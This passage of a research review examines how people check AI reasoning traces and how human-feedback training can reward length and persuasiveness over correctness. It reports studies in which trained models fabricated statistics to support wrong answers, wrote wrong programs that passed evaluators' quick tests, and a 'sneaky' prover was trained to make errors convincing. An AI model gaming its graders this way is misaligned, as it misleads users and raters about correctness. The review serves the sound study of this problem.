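A long reasoning trace is more like the written directions than the highlighted path. It may contain everything a reader needs to find a mistake, but finding the mistake takes a lot of work. In an online survey reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models complained that traces were too long and had no summary. Several couldn't tell which earlier statements a conclusion depended on, and some checked claims by searching the web.

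The researchers built a tool called ReasonDiag to do some of this work. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and uses an LLM to work out which earlier sentences each claim depends on. It looks up factual claims on the web. For logical steps, it translates them into formulas and uses a solver, a program that tests whether formulas are consistent, to check whether each step follows from the ones before it. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

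One participant, a mathematics student, used the display to trace a wrong answer in a 97-step calculation back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another followed a baseball statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as fact.

ReasonDiag flags any small leap in the logic, which could help people notice missing steps. But ordinary reasoning is full of harmless leaps, so the tool also raises many false alarms. The researchers tested it on 13 traces in which people had labelled the mistakes sentence by sentence. It caught 80% of the mistakes, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At these rates, in a hypothetical trace with 100 checkable steps, ten of them wrong, it would flag about 26 steps, including eight of the mistakes. A reader who checked only the flagged steps would miss the other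 two.

Flags are also weaker evidence about the answer than about the steps. The labelled mistakes include ones that the model corrected later, so a trace can have errors marked in red and still end with the right answer. Readers who rejected every answer with a red mark in its trace would probably reject many right answers too.

In interviews, 16 people used ReasonDiag on two traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. These ratings show that people liked the tool and felt that it worked, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors people found, and nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison.

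In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared their tool with plain text. The tool uses an LLM to sort a reasoning trace into four phases, such as a first attempt at the problem and later checks, and to summarize each phase. Users can open a summary to read the original text. Each of the 18 participants saw three traces from R1, one as plain text and two in different interactive displays.

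| | Plain text | Timeline | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether R1's answer was right | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Quality of their summary of R1's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Preferred this display | 1 | 6 | 11 |

People found the displays easier to use and seemed to understand R1's strategy better, but they were no better at judging its answers. Nearly everyone judged correctly with plain text, so there was little room to improve. In one problem, someone sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task was to find the total. R1 probably got few or none of these problems wrong, in which case the experiment had almost no wrong answers for anyone to accept. The displays didn't save a significant amount of time either.

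ReTrace showed that 65% of the steps in R1's trace for the clips problem, and 88% in another trace, were refinements and checks of an answer R1 had already reached. One participant noted that R1 had solved the problem by the end of the second phase. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw many hesitations and repeated checks, but most said that understanding the trace better made them more confident. If that happened with a wrong answer, a clearer display could increase overreliance.

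Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that a display can improve judgments. Their students did better at evaluating explanations when the steps appeared one at a time. But the students had been asked to evaluate the explanations, and someone who just wants an answer may never open the tool.

### Predictions that experiments could test

Before running an experiment on overreliance, researchers could measure how hard the answers are to check. They would pay one group well to judge as many answers correctly as possible, some with an explanation and some without, and record how long correct verdicts take. If the explanation doesn't help this group reject wrong answers faster or more often, the model predicts that it won't reduce overreliance in similar people. A second group would use the same answers in a more natural way, without being told to look for errors, and estimate how likely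 each answer is to be wrong.

The table shows what should happen in the second group if what matters is the effort of checking and the perceived risk of error. F is the rate at which people accept wrong answers.

| Change | Predicted effect | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a claim that readers can test on the spot and that fails when the answer is wrong, at a fixed word count | F falls and acceptance of right answers holds up | F stays the same, even though the first group used the claim to catch errors |
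| Make the same content more laborious to check | F rises towards its level with the bare answer, or above it | F doesn't change |
| Add plausible text that readers can't test | F rises, and people think an error is less likely | F falls, or rises with no change in how likely people think an error is |
| Make the AI wrong less often, and let people learn this | The benefit of a checkable explanation shrinks | The benefit stays the same |
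| Raise the pay for correct answers | F falls if the first group could check the answers, and barely changes if not | F falls equally in both cases |
| Teach some readers the rule that a wrong explanation breaks | F falls for those readers only | F falls equally for readers who didn't learn the rule |

Long explanations often contain some claims that readers can test and others that they can't. An experiment that only made explanations longer would mix the effects of the two, and could find that length helps, harms or does nothing, depending on the proportion of each.

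## What do these findings mean for training AI on human feedback?

When developers train a model on people's judgments, a rater who accepts a wrong answer can affect what the model writes for everyone. If raters prefer longer explanations, the reward model can learn that preference and the AI can then learn it from the reward model, and the preference can become stronger in the process.

### What a longer answer earns

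Suppose the two invented groups from the start of the report are raters, and a model is rewarded whenever they accept its answer. The model would then be rewarded for 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones if its explanations were short, and for 80% and 60% if they were long.

A model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 0.50 + 0.20p with short explanations and 0.60 + 0.20p with long ones. Lengthening the explanation adds 0.10 whether the answer is right or wrong, as much as raising accuracy by 50 percentage points. A model that gives short explanations and is always right gets 0.70, the same as one that gives long explanations and is wrong half the time.

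Training depends on which of a model's outputs score higher than others. When answers can differ in length, only the long ones get the bonus, so training pushes the model to write more of them. If every answer had to be the same length, the bonus would do no harm, because it would add the same amount to every score and the model could score higher only by being right more often.

The signal-detection measures can therefore understate the problem for training. If longer explanations make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, this can be harmless for people who use an AI that is usually right, but in training it rewards the AI for writing more.

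The arithmetic doesn't imply that training must make a model less accurate. Long right answers get the most approval, so a model that could easily become both wordier and more accurate would do both. But writing more is probably easier to learn than being right, and developers usually penalise large changes to the model during training. Suppose a model starts with short answers that are right 60% of the time and ends with long ones that are right 55% of the time. Its approval rises from 0.62 to 0.71, so a developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement.

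The worse raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the more accuracy it takes to match the approval gained from length. If lengthening an explanation adds L to approval, it has the same effect on approval as raising accuracy by L / (H − F), where H and F are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. On the hard exam problems that Palod and colleagues used, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted right answers about six percentage points more often than wrong ones. With raters like these, any feature that added six points to approval would be rewarded as much as going from always wrong to always right. On Kim and colleagues' tricky questions, people who saw no explanation accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so training on their approval would reward errors even without explanations.

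Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because mistakes that differ between raters tend to average out when a reward model learns from thousands of judgments, but a bias they share doesn't.

Raters often compare two outputs instead of judging one. Suppose a rater judges each output separately at the invented rates, picks the one they accept, and tosses a coin if they accept both or neither. They will choose a long answer over an equally correct short one 55% of the time, and a right answer over a wrong one of the same length 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns these percentages into score differences by taking the logarithm of the odds. Length then adds about 0.20 to an answer's score and correctness adds about 0.41, so length still counts about half as much as correctness.

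### Early evidence that training rewards length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from this kind of training came from length, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). They trained models that are small by current standards on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains no human choices, because the "worse" reply in each pair came from a model that had been told to be unhelpful.

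| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not explained by longer answers | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored almost the same as before, and nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was less room to gain by lengthening them.

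The WebGPT choices favoured longer answers about as much as those in the invented example did, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs. The models became confident on only a few pairs, and in most of those the longer answer was the preferred one. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

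The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Models trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the reward model. This looks like strong evidence that the ordinary training taught little beyond length, but the judges were other AI models imitating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these may favour length too. The judges also can't have been responding to length alone. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Learning to write longer answers seems to have made the model more descriptive.

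These tests show that training can reward length, but not that it rewards long wrong answers, because none of them measured whether the answers were right.

### Length in newer preference data and reward models

Later studies mostly agree that raters prefer longer answers but differ on how strongly. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 participants rated responses presented as text or audio, and they rated longer ones higher in both formats, especially text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone poorly predicted people's choices.

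*JudgmentBench* (2026) includes a more direct test. After annotators had compared outputs of different quality, the researchers rewrote the worse output in 300 of the pairs to reverse which output was longer. Based on how people's choices changed, they estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. For example, if annotators had picked the better output 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would be associated with length. The researchers caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, because better outputs may need to be longer.

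AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people, often favor longer answers too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher on one set of questions and up to 3.0 places higher in longer conversations. These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, but the longer answers may have ranked higher partly because they were more complete.

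*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for quality. Five AI judges compared answers with padded versions of them, and complete answers with versions that had been cut short. A judge going only by length would pick the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one going by quality would pick it only in the second. Three judges favoured both the padded answers and the complete ones. Claude, Anthropic's model, picked the complete answers 96% of the time and leaned slightly against the padded ones, so AI judges don't inevitably prefer padding.

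Reward models have also changed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics, where a researcher can shorten or expand an answer without changing whether it is correct. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones penalised them. The researchers accept that length can matter, but think wordiness alone shouldn't lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. That standard is close to this report's concern.

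### Correcting for length

To avoid rewarding length, developers can change the preference data, the reward or both. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does both. It samples pairs so that the longer answer wins less often, and it treats the reward as the sum of a quality part and a length part, then penalizes the length part. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes another approach, which trains one part of the reward model to predict quality and another to predict length, then ignores the length part when training the AI.

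The size of the correction matters. In the invented example, subtracting 0.10 from the score of every long answer exactly removes the advantage of length. Subtracting 0.20 leaves long right answers with 0.60 and short right ones with 0.70, so shortening an answer raises its score as much as a 50-point gain in accuracy would. The recent reward models that penalise wordy answers to maths problems may have been overcorrected in this way.

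Singhal and colleagues removed answer pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with mixed results. On Stack, the trained model's answers became shorter than before training, and the AI judges preferred them to answers from an ordinarily trained model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model matched the human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Penalising length during training prevented the model from learning on two of the three datasets. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), length penalties shortened the model's answers only a little.

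Some prompts call for a long answer, and training can't easily correct for length without affecting these too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which balancing the data and separating out length both made reward models less accurate overall. Both methods also more than doubled the errors on prompts where raters had good reason to prefer the longer answer. The paper also warns that a model that can no longer earn reward by writing more may turn to other features that raters like, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident. In the example, this would replace a 0.10 bonus for length with a 0.10 bonus for confidence.

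### Preferring longer answers and approving wrong ones

Nearly all of these studies show that raters prefer longer answers, which does not establish that length leads them to approve more wrong ones. A rater who prefers the longer of two correct answers may want the extra detail, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for it. If longer answers were also right more often, rewarding length would improve accuracy.

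*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning clinical answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and that the answers that won most often tended to score worse on the criteria that matter most for safety. But this doesn't show that length caused the unsafe choices, because longer answers may also have differed in tone or in how readily they gave advice.

To show that length itself misleads raters, researchers would have to keep the error the same, vary only the length, and count how often people choose the wrong answer. The tests with padded answers do something similar for AI judges. The closest evidence about people comes from the decision experiments, which give only modest support for a large length bonus. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence, but in the hiring experiment, giving three reasons instead of one barely raised agreement. Raters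 may favor an answer more for including an explanation than for making that explanation longer.

### Did training teach models to mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They asked people to judge the models' outputs before and after training.

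For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, but had only three minutes. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. One reward model for the stories had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences that users had expressed on a public website. The reward for programs was whether they passed the two easiest tests, which matched the evaluators' habit of trying a few simple cases.

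| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance rate (F) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since they used their full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

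Wen and colleagues blame the content of the outputs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators tried.

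The study did not control for length, but the figures suggest that a simple length bonus wasn't the main cause of the rise in evaluators' errors. Because the models answered about half of the story questions correctly, a feature that raised approval of right and wrong answers equally would have left the error rate unchanged, as in the invented example. Instead, the error rate rose by 7 to 16 points. The approval and error rates imply that acceptance of right answers fell by roughly 10 points with the specialised reward model and rose by roughly 2 with the general one, so training mostly made the wrong answers more convincing. Length is an even less likely cause for the programs, because the setup capped outputs at 384 tokens.

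It is less clear that ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had seen only about the first 482 tokens of each story during training. By their estimate, that was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models hadn't seen the story at all. Because the models had so little information, the trained model could do little but guess and argue well, and its reward depended almost entirely on being persuasive.

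Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories and using a newer AI model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not rerun the specialised reward model or the programs. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the model that was right 72% of the time could still have learned to make its remaining errors more convincing.

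In a reply published with the LessWrong version of this critique, the original researchers defend their setup, saying that cutting long inputs is common, that people with little time can't check long documents either, and that their experiment still illustrates unintended deception. The second point is reasonable, since raters often judge answers without the information needed to check them. But a developer who noticed that a reward model couldn't see the relevant text would probably fix it. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when approval contains very little information about whether an answer is right.

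A check by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they trained the models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. On the story task, people often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

### How raters differ from people in the decision studies

Most participants in the decision studies saw one AI answer at a time and decided whether to accept it. Raters work differently in several ways, and any of them could make the effects of explanations weaker or stronger:

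- Raters often compare two outputs. If the two give different answers to a question with one right answer, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, which is a warning that a single answer doesn't provide. But if both are wrong, the rater can only reward the more appealing one. Comparing can also be quick. The median comparison in *JudgmentBench* took 1.9 minutes, while scoring outputs against a list of criteria took 4.7.
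- Many raters work repeatedly under written guidelines. Those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tell raters to judge length against what the prompt calls for, so that "yes" is a succinct answer to a yes-or-no question, and adding a restatement and an explanation makes it verbose. Guidelines like these could make raters notice padding, but they don't help anyone find an error. Repetition might teach raters what errors look like, or it might tire them.
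- Some raters are experts, and others have no training at all. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice and removed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the stories, mostly for poor accuracy. The rest still accepted more than 40% of wrong answers before the model had any feedback training. Users of public comparison websites go through no such screening. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes one run by the French government, warns that some may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.
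- Raters may have help from an AI that criticises outputs, writes tests or breaks a task into parts. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on errors that are subtle and misleading. It would do little for length bias if the helper shared the bias, as several AI judges do.

Raters also usually report which output is better, a judgment that covers tone, completeness and usefulness as well as correctness. A rater who spots a mistake may still prefer the answer that contains it if the rest is more useful. The time raters spend is also an uncertain guide to how carefully they read. In *ResponseRank* (2025), annotators took longer over longer texts, but the researchers suggest that some may have skimmed them.

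Acceptance rates from decision studies therefore can't be used directly in calculations about real training, and a developer would have to measure the rates among its own raters.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding a model only when its final answer is correct, so that a wrong answer gets no reward, whatever its length. A program can often check the answer for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), this is now the main way developers train reasoning traces.

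Removing the reward for being persuasive doesn't make the reasoning easier to check, however. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. They did worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

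Length can therefore grow even when no rater rewards it, so we can't conclude from a current model's long trace that human approval made it long.

Roytburg and colleagues found something similar across 12 open reasoning models. They gave two much weaker models the first part of a stronger model's trace and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to have less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39, and still −0.37 after allowing for length). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2 was an exception, ranking joint third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The test used traces that led to right answers and measured what weak models could do with them, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more errors with more helpful traces.

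Many tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a document, have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can have human or AI graders judge the final response without seeing the reasoning that came before it. Training then doesn't directly reward reasoning for looking careful. But the final response usually includes an explanation, which graders do read, so the pressure to persuade remains in the part that most users see. If a separate model summarises the reasoning and people rate the summaries, a developer could also train that model to write persuasive summaries, even if the reasoning was never trained to persuade.

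### Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to train for checkability directly. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether each solution is correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could train both models as follows:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
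2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start another round.

The sneaky prover should help correct a verifier that favors long solutions. If the verifier gave all long solutions higher scores, the sneaky prover could exploit this with long wrong solutions, and in the next round the verifier would be trained on many of those labelled as wrong. A feature that makes right and wrong solutions equally convincing doesn't help the verifier tell them apart, so the verifier should gradually stop rewarding it. Ordinary human feedback training has no such step unless someone tells raters which answers were wrong.

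The researchers also tested a version closer to ordinary feedback training, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. With the weaker verifiers, this training could continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally made it harder to exploit, but they found no clear improvement in how well people could check the solutions. They warn that this human test had design flaws.

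In the main experiment, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax. People also found it harder over the rounds to spot errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from another flawed pilot. Training a model to write checkable solutions in this way therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, and the developer has to keep the two apart.

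The method has so far worked only in a narrow setting. The researchers tested it on school mathematics, needed known answers, and got poor results when the verifier was far smaller than the prover or the same size. It is also easier to check a school mathematics solution in 45 seconds than an answer to most questions for which people rely on an AI.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to remove the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The first model's answers don't change, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The paper reports that the rewritten solutions looked easier to check, but leaves tests with people to future work.

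Such a translator produces something close to a post-hoc explanation. The game is designed to reward translations that are faithful to the original solution, so that a wrong solution should still look wrong after translation. If the translator hid the mistakes instead, it would produce the kind of fluent argument for a wrong answer that misled people in the decision studies.
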